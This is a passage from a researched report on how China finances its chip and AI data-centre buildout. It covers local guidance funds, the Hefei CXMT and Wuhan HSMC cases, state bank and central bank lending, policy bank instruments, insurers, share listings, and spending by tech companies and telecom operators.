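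That total counts the first 4 billion twice, because it is also part of the 16 billion. The sub-funds may also miss their target. If they have raised 43 percent of it, they have about 6.9 billion, and if they have invested half of that, companies have received about 3.4 billion. On paper, the city has still raised a good amount of extra money, but much of it came from other parts of the state.

Adding up fund sizes can count the same money more than once, as shown in the draft prospectus that CXMT (2025), the Hefei memory maker, filed before its stock-market listing. Two Hefei guidance funds hold 20 percent, or 2.5 billion yuan, of a 12.5 billion yuan provincial technology fund. The provincial fund supplied 5 billion of a 5.5 billion yuan Hefei fund, which put its money into a 15.2 billion yuan partnership that owns 27 percent of one of CXMT's fabs. The provincial fund, the Hefei fund and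 the partnership total 33.2 billion yuan, but 10.5 billion of that had already been counted.

Some of the "outside" money in this chain came from CXMT itself. One of its subsidiaries holds almost 40 percent of the provincial fund, and the parent company holds 31 percent of the partnership. If each investor's money moved down the chain in proportion to its stake, only about 1 billion yuan from the two guidance funds reached the fab by this route.

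### How large are the funds in total?

In early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 percent. Another count found more than 1,800 funds at the end of 2021, with an estimated target of 10.18 trillion. Both totals add up the targets of funds at every level of government, so they include money that was only promised and count some money twice. A reasonable estimate is that the funds announced about 10 trillion yuan and raised perhaps half of it, though the evidence is several years old.

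The chip share is harder to estimate. South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors* (2021) cites public reports that local governments had set up guidance funds of more than 300 billion yuan for their own chip industries. This is about 3 percent of the national target, but nearly as much as the first two phases of the Big Fund raised together. The figure leaves out general-purpose funds, such as the two Hefei funds behind CXMT's fab, and shares that cities buy directly.

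*Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (Han, 2020) reports a much larger figure, Caixin's calculation that about 50 large chip manufacturers had taken in 1.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2019. That includes money from every source, so it isn't an estimate of local support. There seems to be no reliable total for AI. Many of the funds that invest in AI companies also cover software, robots or electronics in general.

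### Hefei and CXMT

In 2016, Zhu Yiming, the founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, wanted to make DRAM in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China. Private investors thought the business too expensive and Samsung and SK Hynix too far ahead. The city took 80 percent of the first phase of a memory project planned to cost 150 billion yuan, according to Cao in *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*.

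A company under Hefei's state assets regulator put 6.7 billion yuan into a partnership that invests only in CXMT. It also bought a stake in CXMT directly. The partnership's other large investor contributed 7 billion yuan. By the start of 2022, the company and the partnership together held 49 percent of CXMT, which they had paid for with cash, land rights and physical assets. Hefei Industry Investment, a city holding company, later bought into the Xinqiao fab. The contributions that the prospectus attributes to these Hefei bodies total about 27 billion yuan, or 34 billion including the partnership's other large investor.

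Twenty other investors, including Alibaba, several insurers and a Shenzhen state company, paid 18.6 billion yuan for new CXMT shares in February 2022. CXMT sold more shares in 2024 and 2025 for about 17 billion yuan. It used the money to expand three fabs, each with its own company and shareholders.

| Fab company | Capital paid in (billion yuan) | Total assets, June 2025 (billion yuan) | Owners |
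|---|---|---|---|
| Changxin Memory, Hefei | 23.9 | 78.4 | CXMT, 100 percent |
| Changxin Xinqiao, Hefei | 53.6 | 98.8 | Two partnerships, 54.4 percent; Big Fund phase II, 27.0; Hefei Industry Investment, 15.2; CXMT directly, 3.4 |
| Changxin Jidian, Beijing | 50.8 | 99.8 | CXMT, 31.7 percent; three Beijing companies, 43.6; Big Fund phase II, 24.7 |

CXMT owns less than half of each of its second and third fabs but controls them through voting agreements with other shareholders. Splitting the ownership let Hefei, Beijing and the Big Fund share the cost. Because of the split, a freeze on CXMT alone would cover the oldest fab under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, but not automatically the other two.

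CXMT's investors waited years for a return. The company had accumulated losses of 40.9 billion yuan by June 2025. DRAM prices fell 44 percent in 2023 and recovered the following year. New investors paid 2.22 yuan a share in 2022 and only 2.63 in June 2025. In December 2024 an affiliate of the property developer Country Garden sold its CXMT shares for 2 billion yuan, at the price investors had paid almost three years earlier.

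CXMT listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and closed its first day at 49 yuan a share. At that price, Hefei's holdings were worth about 1.1 trillion yuan, or nearly 76 percent of the city's annual output, according to Caixin's *CXMT Bet Offers a New Fiscal Playbook for Local Governments* (2026). The shares that Country Garden's affiliate had sold for 2 billion yuan would have been worth about 44 billion. Hefei's state bodies still own about a third of the company, based on figures in Zhu's *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'* (2026).

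Supporters of the "Hefei model" also count the benefits to the rest of the city. Yicai's *CXMT's DRAM Plant in Hefei Is Boosting Surrounding Economic Development* reports that suppliers and service firms have moved in around the plant and pushed up demand for rented homes. Hefei's investments in the display maker BOE and the electric car maker NIO were also successes.

The 1.1 trillion yuan is a paper gain, however, and selling a large part of the stake could push the price down. Almost all of the gain appeared in the 13 months after the last private share sale. In mid-2025, an auditor would have seen large losses and a share price that had barely moved. Hefei deserves credit for holding on when a private fund might have sold, but its method looks much better now than it did before the value of memory companies surged.

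### Wuhan and HSMC

Wuhan already had a successful memory maker, YMTC, in its Donghu development zone, but Dongxihu, a district on the other side of the city, wanted a chip industry too. In November 2017 the district set up Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) with a Beijing company that was four days old. The Chinese business site 36Kr investigated the project and concluded that HSMC was a fraud and that its founders had no experience in chips (translated in Boyd 2021, *Billion Dollar Heist*).

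The plan was to spend 128 billion yuan on a two-phase factory for advanced 14- and 7-nanometre logic chips. On paper the district risked little. According to the South China Morning Post, it paid 200 million yuan for 10 percent of the company, and the Beijing firm promised 1.8 billion yuan for the other 90 percent but never paid it.

In practice the district seems to have put in far more. By January 2019 HSMC had received 6.5 billion yuan, all from Dongxihu, according to 36Kr. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) cites a 2020 local government report showing that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion had never arrived. At most 15.7 billion did, and it is unclear how much of this was district money and how much was debt.

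HSMC looked credible at first. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, as chief executive, and his reputation helped it buy a lithography machine from ASML. HSMC held a ceremony when the machine arrived that December. A month later the company pledged the machine to Wuhan Rural Commercial Bank as security for a loan of 580 million yuan, describing it as new and unused.

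By then a court had frozen part of the land over a dispute with a contractor, and construction had largely stopped. In January 2020 unpaid builders marched into the district government's offices. Engineers found serious faults in the factory, such as a ceiling too low for the lithography machine. Chiang resigned in June, and in November the district took over the whole company, having found no one to rescue it.

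HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having made a chip. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left* (2021) describes a site with three unfinished buildings and a few idle cranes, where the company's name had been covered up on a nearby bus stop sign. Equipment suppliers and builders were still waiting to be paid.

### Do local funds waste money or find winners?

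Critics of the system can cite many failures besides HSMC. The South China Morning Post reported that more than ten high-profile, government-backed chip projects had failed in the previous two years, including a $3 billion project in Nanjing. In October 2020 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, complained that companies had "blindly taken on projects" without experience, technology or skilled workers.

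Defenders reply that nobody can know in advance which projects will work. One investor told the newspaper that the tide had to wash away the sand and leave the gold. Their case is stronger if the whole country is treated as one investor, because the 15.7 billion yuan that reached HSMC is less than 2 percent of Hefei's paper gain from CXMT. Some of the benefit of the spending can also outlast a failed company, as when HSMC's engineers soon had offers from other chip firms.

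But Hefei's gains do not pay Wuhan's debts, and HSMC is a poor example of a reasonable experiment. Hefei backed a founder who already ran a chip company, while Wuhan's Dongxihu district backed people with no record in the industry. Basic checks could have stopped HSMC without discouraging risky but serious plans. The case for many attempts is stronger when competent teams try different technologies than when each city wants its own version of the same factory.

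Duplication also uses up engineers and equipment that Beijing cannot replace just by spending more yuan. Experienced engineers are scarce, and foreign governments are tightening restrictions on sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, so a failed fab's financial losses understate the harm to China. HSMC's lithography machine served as loan collateral while other Chinese companies struggled to buy one.

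### Beijing's new rules and its new fund

The State Council's rules of January 2025 address many of these problems. They forbid governments from setting up funds to attract companies to their area, and encourage them to reduce or drop local investment quotas. A government should not, in principle, have two funds in the same industry. Counties need approval from a higher level to start a fund, and provinces must guard against duplicate investment. Under the rules, managers' fees should generally depend on money paid in or invested, so managers have less reason to announce an inflated target.

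The State Council told officials to accept normal investment risk and not to judge a fund by one project or one year. Managers who did their checks properly should not be blamed for losses. This should make it easier to back another company like CXMT, but it also makes honest checks more important.

*Alternative Funds 2025* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that local governments have begun to write these ideas into their own rules. Guidance funds can take a larger share of a venture fund, accept longer terms and judge its results as a whole. Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the NDRC issued a trial regulation on evaluating where government funds invest, which also calls for closer coordination between national and local funds.

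The effect on chip investment is still hard to see. The 2025 rules require governments to keep paying what they owe to existing funds, and encourage but do not force overlapping funds to merge, so most of the old duplication could last for years. The rules also leave in place a mayor's main reason for wanting a local factory, which is that the jobs and taxes stay in the city.

In December 2025 Beijing also launched its own fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, with 100 billion yuan of central money and the aim of mobilising 1 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025), which lists semiconductors among the fund's industries. The Finance Ministry raised the central money by issuing ultra-long-term debt, The Edge Singapore reported. By February 2026 a senior official was already describing the fund as having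 an "estimated total scale" of 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund's three regional funds show the same gap between reported value and recorded contributions, on a smaller scale. Each had a total value of over 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) lists contributions from company records of 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in all.

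The new fund is unlikely to finance many fabs. The regional funds look for start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan and can invest at most 50 million in each, according to Particle.news' *China Launches Three Hard-Tech VC Funds Under New National Guidance Program*. The maximum investment is less than a thousandth of the capital behind CXMT's Xinqiao fab. The fund could help a new AI chip designer or a maker of a missing component, but large factories will still depend on the Big Fund, banks and rich cities.

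### Debt and land

Local governments have long raised money by selling rights to use land, mostly to property developers. This income has shrunk since the property market turned down in 2021, but cities still owe debts they took on before then. The State Council now forbids local governments to finance their fund contributions through irregular borrowing, or to force state companies and banks to contribute. A city with falling land income therefore has to find the money in its ordinary budget, which also pays for schools and wages.

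Wuhan shows how tight those budgets can be. In May 2023 the city published a list of 259 debtors and urged them to pay, according to Central Banking's *Wuhan’s finance regulator asks hundreds of firms to repay debts*. Its tax revenue had fallen 8.5 percent in the first quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Fiscal Cliff' for Chinese Local Governments... Debt List Disclosure 'Debt Collection'*. One of the debtors, a district finance bureau, owed only 500,000 yuan. A few years earlier, one of Wuhan's districts had reportedly put billions into HSMC.

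Caixin's commentary on CXMT presents Hefei as a model for replacing land income with gains on shares. That works only for a city that already holds a stake in a valuable company and can sell some of it. Most cities do not, and those that most need new income are the least able to wait ten years for it. Cities also cannot issue national debt as Beijing can, so a long squeeze on local budgets would leave the central government and the state banks to pay for more of the chip industry.

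## How do state banks, insurers and stock markets finance the buildout?

Chinese banks have far more money to put into chips and data centres than the Big Fund or any city. Their outstanding yuan loans totalled 283.44 trillion yuan at the end of September 2026, according to central bank figures reported by Shanghai Securities News (2026). That is more than 800 times the registered capital of the Big Fund's third phase. The state owns the largest banks, and the central bank and the Finance Ministry reward them for lending to favoured industries. Insurers and stock-market investors supply smaller sums, mostly by buying shares.

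### Ordinary loans

If a chip maker fails, a state bank that made it an ordinary loan takes the loss. That loss falls first on the bank's shareholders, the largest of which is the state. The average interest rate on new company loans was slightly below 3 percent in September 2026, about 0.2 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to the People's Bank of China's *2026年第三季度中国货币政策执行报告* (2026). A start-up with no profits would normally pay more than this average.

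The six largest state banks made more than 9.4 trillion yuan of new loans in 2025 (Jiang, 2026, *Trillions in credit flow to back quality growth*). At the end of that year, ICBC had 6 trillion yuan of what it calls technology loans, China Construction Bank had 5.25 trillion and Agricultural Bank of China had 4.7 trillion, according to the news site Huanqiu. Across the whole banking system, loans to high-tech companies stood at 22.09 trillion yuan at the end of September 2026, up 17.2 percent from a year earlier (Ren and Wu, 2026, *三季度末我国科技型中小企业获贷率为51.1%*). That is an increase of about 3.2 trillion yuan.

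Only a small part of this money goes to chips and AI. China certifies companies as high-tech in many industries, including medicine and new materials. Any loan to a certified company counts toward the total, even one for a warehouse. There seems to be no national figure for loans to chip makers or AI companies.

### Bank of China's AI programme

Bank of China has published more about its AI lending than most of its rivals. In early 2025 it launched a programme for the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, and promised at least 1 trillion yuan of support over five years. By the end of June 2026 it had more than 640 billion yuan of credit outstanding to over 5,200 AI companies, according to Caixin's *中国银行 2026 年中期业绩观察* (2026), a promotional article based on the bank's own data. In October the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, said it had supplied more than 660 billion yuan, according to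 JRJ's *中国银行董事长葛海蛟：中行累计为20万家企业提供科技贷款支持，与超5200家人工智能产业链企业建立合作* (2026).

The bank has almost certainly not paid out 660 billion yuan of new money in 21 months, although it seems to have delivered two thirds of its five-year promise in that time. The June figure is a balance, so it includes credit to companies that were already customers before the programme began. The Chinese term for this credit, *shouxin*, also covers guarantees and other commitments that may never require the bank to pay out cash.

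The growth in the balance since the launch would be a better test, but neither source gives it. If the June and October figures measure the same thing, the bank added roughly 20 billion yuan in under four months. It would have needed to add about 60 billion in that time to be on track for the promised 1 trillion over five years. Both figures are rounded, so this is only a rough check.

About 73 billion yuan of Bank of China's credit supports some 260 AI companies that are expanding abroad. This lending is riskier under sanctions than a yuan loan for a factory in Hefei. The bank also buys shares in small amounts. It has invested more than 100 million yuan each in Galbot, the robot maker that the Big Fund also backed, and Origin Quantum, a quantum computing company.

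In September 2026 the bank started a second programme for computing power. Yicai's *中国银行启动“一网三融”算力金融生态共建行动* (2026) reports that the bank and its partners will provide at least 300 billion yuan between 2026 and 2030 and support at least 100 large AI data centres. The partners include China's three state phone companies, the insurer PICC and the leasing arm of China Development Bank. The total averages at least 60 billion yuan a year, but here too it covers several kinds of finance, and some of it may be insurance or leases.

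### Cheap money from the central bank

The People's Bank of China does not usually lend to companies. Under a scheme called relending, a commercial bank makes a loan of an approved type and then borrows from the central bank against it at a low rate. The low rate makes the loan more profitable, but the commercial bank still bears the risk because it must repay the central bank even if its customer defaults.

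The central bank's relending scheme for technology and equipment upgrades has grown quickly from its earlier limit of 500 billion yuan. The bank added 300 billion in 2025, according to its report for the last quarter of that year, and raised the limit to 1.2 trillion in 2026. Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan* reports that the bank cut the scheme's rate from 1.75 to 1.25 percent and that the scheme now covers 14 sectors, including AI and electronics. In late September the bank raised the limit again, to 1.4 trillion (Shen 2026, *中国人民银行调整完善若干货币政策工具，增加科技创新和技术改造再贷款额度2000亿元*).

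The September decision also let banks borrow the full amount of each loan from the central bank, up from 60 percent. For example, a bank that lends 100 million yuan at 3 percent collects 3 million a year in interest. It can now borrow all 100 million for 1.25 million a year, leaving 1.75 million for wages, losses and profit. Under the old rule, it had to find 40 million from deposits or other sources.

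Officials said in July 2026 that banks had made 1.5 trillion yuan of such loans by the end of April, according to a translation on the investment site Webull (2026). Bank of China had more than 210 billion yuan of them outstanding in June. The scheme targets smaller technology companies and firms replacing equipment, so it probably helps makers of chip components more than new fabs.

The Finance Ministry also subsidises some of these loans. It pays 1.5 percentage points of the interest on equipment-upgrade loans, which would halve the cost of borrowing at 3 percent. A separate subsidy at the same rate covers loans to small and medium private companies for up to two years. The Finance Ministry's notice on these loans (2026) lists AI and servers as eligible fields. It limits the subsidy to 50 million yuan of loans per company, so a company can save at most 750,000 yuan a year, which is trivial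 compared with the cost of a large fab.

### Policy banks and project capital

China has three policy banks: China Development Bank, the Export-Import Bank and the Agricultural Development Bank. They raise money mainly by selling bonds, and they too can borrow from the central bank, under a scheme called pledged supplementary lending. In September 2026 the central bank cut the one-year rate on these loans from 1.75 to 1.5 percent, Shen reported. It also opened the scheme to six kinds of infrastructure network, one of them for computing power. If a policy bank's loan goes bad, the bank bears the loss, with the central government behind it.

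Chinese rules require the owners of a large project to put up a minimum share of its cost themselves, so loans cannot cover all of it. Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion yuan and its owners must supply 2 billion but have only 1.3 billion. Banks may be unable to go ahead even if they are ready to lend the other 8 billion.

In 2025 Beijing created what it calls new policy financial instruments to fill such gaps. A policy bank supplies the missing 700 million yuan, which counts as project capital, so the commercial banks can then lend. The policy banks placed 500 billion yuan through these instruments in 2025 and another 800 billion by 28 October 2026, according to Zhang and Liu (2026, *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放*). Of the 2026 money, China Development Bank placed 365 billion, the Agricultural Development Bank 315 billion and the Export-Import Bank 120 billion.

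Du (2026), in *8000亿新型政策性金融工具已投放，三家银行支持方向差异化互补*, reported that the projects that received the 2026 money will cost more than 11.5 trillion yuan in total. The instruments cover about 7 percent of that. Some of the projects, such as a new railway in Shandong, might have found the capital elsewhere, so the instruments should not be credited with the whole 11.5 trillion.

Official summaries put AI first among the uses of this money, but the projects they name are modest. China Development Bank's *国开行积极发挥主力行作用 优质高效完成国开新型政策性金融工具3650亿元投放任务* (2026) reports 38 AI projects out of roughly 1,400. Three of them, all data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, received a total of 780 million yuan. The bank also put 2.8 billion yuan into a chip factory and production line at Wuhan Xinxin, a project it classifies under the digital economy. The largest chip investment Du describes is 9 billion yuan from the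 Export-Import Bank for a production base in Guangdong.

Those chip factories and data centres received about 12.6 billion yuan, or 1.6 percent of the 800 billion. The true share is higher, because the banks have named only some of their projects. It can't be calculated from the larger totals, which combine AI with other fields. China Development Bank, for example, reports 179 billion yuan for a group of fields that includes AI, green energy and consumer services, and it counts homes for the elderly as consumer services.

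Project capital, like shares, is repaid only after loans when a project fails, so a policy bank that supplied it could lose all of it. Analysts at the rating agency China Lianhe, cited by Du, want clear rules on how the policy banks will get their money out and who will carry the risk. They warn that without such rules the instruments could add to hidden debt, which local governments keep off their books. For example, a city might quietly promise to buy out the policy bank's share, in which case the city would bear the loss.

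### Insurers and "patient capital"

Life insurers collect premiums for decades before paying out most of the money, so they can wait longer for a return than most investors. In July 2026 China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan partnership to invest mainly in chip companies. Feng (2026) reported in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that the partnership would back chip designers and other companies with strong technology of their own. China Life is supplying 4.999 billion yuan, according to Li (2026) in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*. Its partner, a sister company, is adding almost nothing, so China Life and its shareholders would bear nearly all of any loss.

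The insurer described the fund as part of its duty to support national strategy and provide "long-term and patient capital". That week the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had published three commentaries in three days calling for more such capital. Xu Siwei, chairman of the state investment company China Reform Holdings, wrote all three.

A month earlier, CXMT had formed a similar fund of 3.91 billion yuan with other companies and state investors. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) reported that CXMT's subsidiary held 30 percent, a Guangdong trust company 29.4 percent and a fund backed by the Shanghai government 20 percent. Alibaba and the toolmaker AMEC held smaller stakes. Chip makers that raised money from the state are now investing in younger companies.

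Together these funds total less than 9 billion yuan, and one new memory fab costs several times as much. Insurers could become far more important if regulators and the party pushed them to invest a larger share of their assets, but they owe their customers pensions and death benefits, which limits how much risk they can sensibly take.

### Shares sold in Shanghai and Hong Kong

A company that lists in Shanghai sells its new shares for yuan, mainly to Chinese funds and households. Foreigners can later buy many Shanghai shares through a trading link with Hong Kong, but their money goes to the sellers, not the company. A chip maker would therefore keep the cash it raised in its offering even if all American investors sold their shares.

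CXMT's Shanghai offering in July 2026 shows how much money Chinese investors can provide. The company planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan and raised about 58 billion. It could have raised much more, since the shares it sold were worth about 328 billion yuan at the end of their first day of trading. The investors who received shares in the offering gained the difference. Anyone who bought at the closing price took on the risk that memory prices would fall, and no state bank or fund has promised to cover those losses.

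Investors in a Hong Kong listing pay in Hong Kong dollars, which the city's authorities keep within a narrow range against the US dollar. The company can use the proceeds to buy foreign equipment or pay staff abroad, which a yuan loan is less suited to, but the US government can disrupt a Hong Kong listing more easily than a yuan loan.

Chinese AI chip designers have listed in both Shanghai (Moore Threads) and Hong Kong (Biren). Bank of China invested in both companies, arranged syndicated loans for them and worked on their share offerings, according to a promotional article in Caixin. The bank's Hong Kong arm also handled investors' payments for the Hong Kong listing of Manycore Tech, a software company. A Chinese state bank may therefore be the first to hold the money raised, even when the investors are foreign.

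The central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, regards this use of share capital as a strength. According to Xinhua's *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (2026), he said in December 2026 that China's main AI model developers relied more on shares and made little use of complicated debt, while AI investment in some countries depended heavily on risky borrowing. Fabs and data centres, which have land and machines to offer as security, borrow much more than model developers.

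Technology companies can also sell bonds. Bank of China helped sell 44.2 billion yuan of them in the first half of 2026. Bondholders take the loss if the company fails, although in 2025 the central bank set up a 200 billion yuan facility to share some of that risk.

### How much have chip companies raised in 2026?

By one count, investors put 331.1 billion yuan into China's chip industry in the first three quarters of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, took the figure from the investment database CVSource, which recorded 1,475 deals averaging about 224 million yuan each.

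CVSource mainly tracks purchases of stakes in companies, so the 331.1 billion yuan total probably leaves out bank loans and chip makers' spending from their own profits. Huxiu does not explain whether the total includes stock-market offerings and mergers, which could make a large difference. CXMT's offering alone was equal to more than a sixth of the total, and SMIC's share swap, which brought in no new money, was equal to about an eighth. The total is best read as a sign of strong investor interest in chips, not as a measure of the industry's spending on factories.

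### Can China afford it?

A draft government plan would put 2 trillion yuan into AI data centres over five years, or 400 billion a year. The Big Fund's third phase would add about 34 billion a year at its expected pace, bringing the annual total to about 434 billion yuan.

Banks can supply that easily. Yuan loans grew by 4.8 percent, or about 13 trillion yuan, in the year to September 2026. This growth understates how much banks can lend, because they can also relend what borrowers repay. A broader measure is national saving, the income that households, companies and the government do not consume, which limits how much China can invest without borrowing abroad. China's output was 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). The country has saved more than 40 percent of its output for many years, so 40 percent is a cautious assumption.

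| Yearly amount | Trillion yuan | 434 billion yuan as a share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yuan loans, year to September 2026 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| National saving, at 40 percent of output | 56.1 | 0.8 |
| Economic output, 2025 | 140.2 | 0.3 |

China could still finance the programme in yuan without foreign lenders if it were twice as large, though foreign suppliers might not accept yuan. According to a Yicai headline, new direct investment in China's computing network will total 4 trillion yuan over 2026 to 2030, or 800 billion a year. Adding the Big Fund brings the total to 834 billion a year, which is 6.4 percent of the growth in loans and about 1.5 percent of saving.

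### What it costs at home

Chinese banks earn little on what they lend. Bank of China's net interest margin, which is the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, as a share of its interest-earning assets, was 1.27 percent in the first half of 2026 (China Securities Journal, 2026). That margin has to cover staff, taxes and bad loans. If the bank recovers nothing from a failed loan of 100 million yuan, it loses a year's margin on almost 8 billion yuan of other lending.

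Low lending rates are one reason for the thin margins. The average rate on new company loans fell by 2.5 percentage points between the second half of 2018 and December 2025, according to Huanqiu. Margins may have stopped falling, since Bank of China's was 0.01 points higher than a year earlier. But when banks earn too little to build up their own capital, the government has to borrow to supply it. In September 2026 the Finance Ministry was preparing to sell 300 billion yuan of special bonds to strengthen the capital of eight state financial companies, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *央行：增加科技创新和技术改造再贷款额度2000亿元* (2026). That money supports all of their business, not just technology loans.

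Bad loans are harder to judge because many of the technology loans are recent. Young technology companies often have little collateral. Bank of China now bases its lending decisions more on a company's technology and less on its accounts and collateral. This may help it find good companies, but loan officers can misjudge a chip design.

Even large losses would be small relative to the whole banking system. If banks financed the entire 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan and never recovered a fifth of it, they would lose 400 billion yuan. That is about one and a half times Bank of China's 2025 profit of 257.9 billion yuan (Xinhua, *Bank of China reports rising revenue, profit in 2025*), but only 0.14 percent of all yuan loans. The losses might also take years to appear, because a state bank can keep extending a loan to a state-backed borrower that cannot repay it.

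Technology loans do not appear to have taken credit away from other borrowers. Property loans fell by 5.2 percent, or about 2.7 trillion yuan, in the year to September 2026, and loans to households fell by 2 percent. But interest rates also fell, and they should have risen if banks were short of money to lend. It is more likely that families did not want to borrow. BOFIT's *Growth of China’s credit stock slowed last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, found that household loans shrank in 2025 even though the government was subsidising the interest on consumer loans. The fall in property lending was also about six times the yearly cost of the data-centre plan and the Big Fund together, which left banks with plenty of room to lend.

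The greater risk is that the money earns too little. BOFIT put total financing at 315 percent of China's output at the end of 2025, after a year in which bank loans grew faster than the economy. The central bank's report for the third quarter of 2026 lists strong supply and weak demand among the country's problems, and cheap loans for new factories add to supply. For now, banks can lend to chip makers at under 3 percent partly because few other customers want loans. If households and property developers began to borrow again, rates would probably rise, and Beijing would have to pay larger subsidies to keep chip and data-centre loans at today's rates.

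## Who pays for AI data centres, and what do compute vouchers do?

Private technology companies pay for most of the AI data centres being built in China, using revenue and money from selling shares. State phone companies rank second but spend far less. Local governments mainly subsidise the rent that users pay for computing power and the electricity that data centres consume. The state is therefore a smaller direct investor in data centres than in chip factories, though a national plan that officials were drafting in June 2026 could change that.

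### What each group spends

Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, spent 67.8 billion yuan on buildings, servers and other long-lasting assets between April and June 2026. It spent another 50.5 billion between July and September, 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Rao, 2026). Yicai reported that Alibaba was adding computing power faster but also paying higher prices for chip components. The increase in spending therefore overstates how much more equipment it bought.

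In August Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and promised to spend all of it on AI. That is nearly 70 billion yuan, about as much as the company spent in the April–June quarter.

Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, has overtaken it. Tencent's capital spending (the accounting term for such purchases) was 81.4 billion yuan between July and September, according to CNFOL's *800亿砸向算力！腾讯加码投入+外部约束升级 国产算力迎自主可控机遇(附股)* (2026). That was more than six times the figure a year earlier. Tencent also pays suppliers in advance to secure chips and computing power. Comparing its cash flow with and without these prepayments suggests they came to about 86 billion yuan that quarter, more than its capital spending.

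ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not listed on a stock exchange and publishes no comparable accounts, so the private total is larger than these two companies' figures.

China's three state telecom operators spent 117.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 40 billion of it on computing, according to C114's *运营商CAPEX大拆解* (2026). Their computing budgets grew by more than 80 percent in a year, while China Mobile cut spending on its communications network.

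| Company | Period in 2026 | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Of which computing (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April–September | 118.2 | Not separated |
| Tencent | April–September | About 134 | Not separated |
| China Mobile | January–June | 61.0 | 15.6 |
| China Telecom | January–June | 32.4 | About 15.6 |
| China Unicom | January–June | 24.1 | About 8.9 |

Over six months, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about six times as much as the operators spent on computing. The comparison is rough because the two private companies' figures include ordinary cloud equipment and data centres outside China. But even if only half of their money went into AI data centres in China, that would be about three times what the operators spent on computing.

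Figures for computing capacity support the same conclusion. The operators report a combined 277 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), about an eighth of the national total in June. China Telecom's figure includes some capacity that belongs to other companies.

The operators' money comes mostly from phone and internet customers, not the state budget. They could invest more if the government, as their main owner, accepted smaller dividends. China Mobile planned to pay shareholders 54.4 billion yuan for the first half of the year, according to Securities Daily's *三大运营商谋篇“词元经济”* (2026), three and a half times what it spent on computing.

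Local government spending on AI data centres is the hardest to measure. It comes through guidance funds, vouchers and cheap electricity, and there seems to be no national total.

The US government can restrict some of the private money more easily than the operators' money. Alibaba's shares trade in New York as well as Hong Kong, so a ban on Americans buying them, like the one on SMIC, would make another large share sale harder. The ban would not affect the yuan that Alibaba earns from Chinese shoppers and cloud customers. China Mobile has been under such a ban for years, and its computing budget still grew by about 70 percent in the year to June 2026.

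Access to chips may limit the private companies sooner than finance does. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might cut its long-term computing-power target and its total investment because governments were changing their computing policies. A new American rule had just restricted chip exports to Malaysia and other countries, and the computing power that data centres could rent to Chinese customers. Wu still expected Alibaba's investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028. He expected its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as its chip unit, T-Head, delivered more processors.

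### The draft national plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The planning agency, the NDRC, was leading the work, according to the summary in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The plan would connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028, and China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips.

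The 80 percent minimum is less of a change than it sounds. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had already barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive any state money. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia has since confirmed that it will stop selling its H200 accelerators to China. Chinese operators may therefore exceed the minimum simply because they can't buy the alternatives.

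Paying for the plan would be a much larger change. It would take about 400 billion yuan a year. The three operators planned to spend about 260 billion on everything in 2026, and at the first-half rate only about 90 billion of that would go on computing. Even if they stopped building phone networks and spent the whole budget on computing, it would not cover the plan. The operators earned a combined profit of about 103 billion yuan in the first half, so a year's profits would cover about half of the plan's yearly cost. The rest would have to come from borrowing, other investors or the government, and Constantin's article mentions sovereign debt as one source. China's banks could easily lend such sums in yuan, but the borrowers would have to earn enough from the data centres to repay them.

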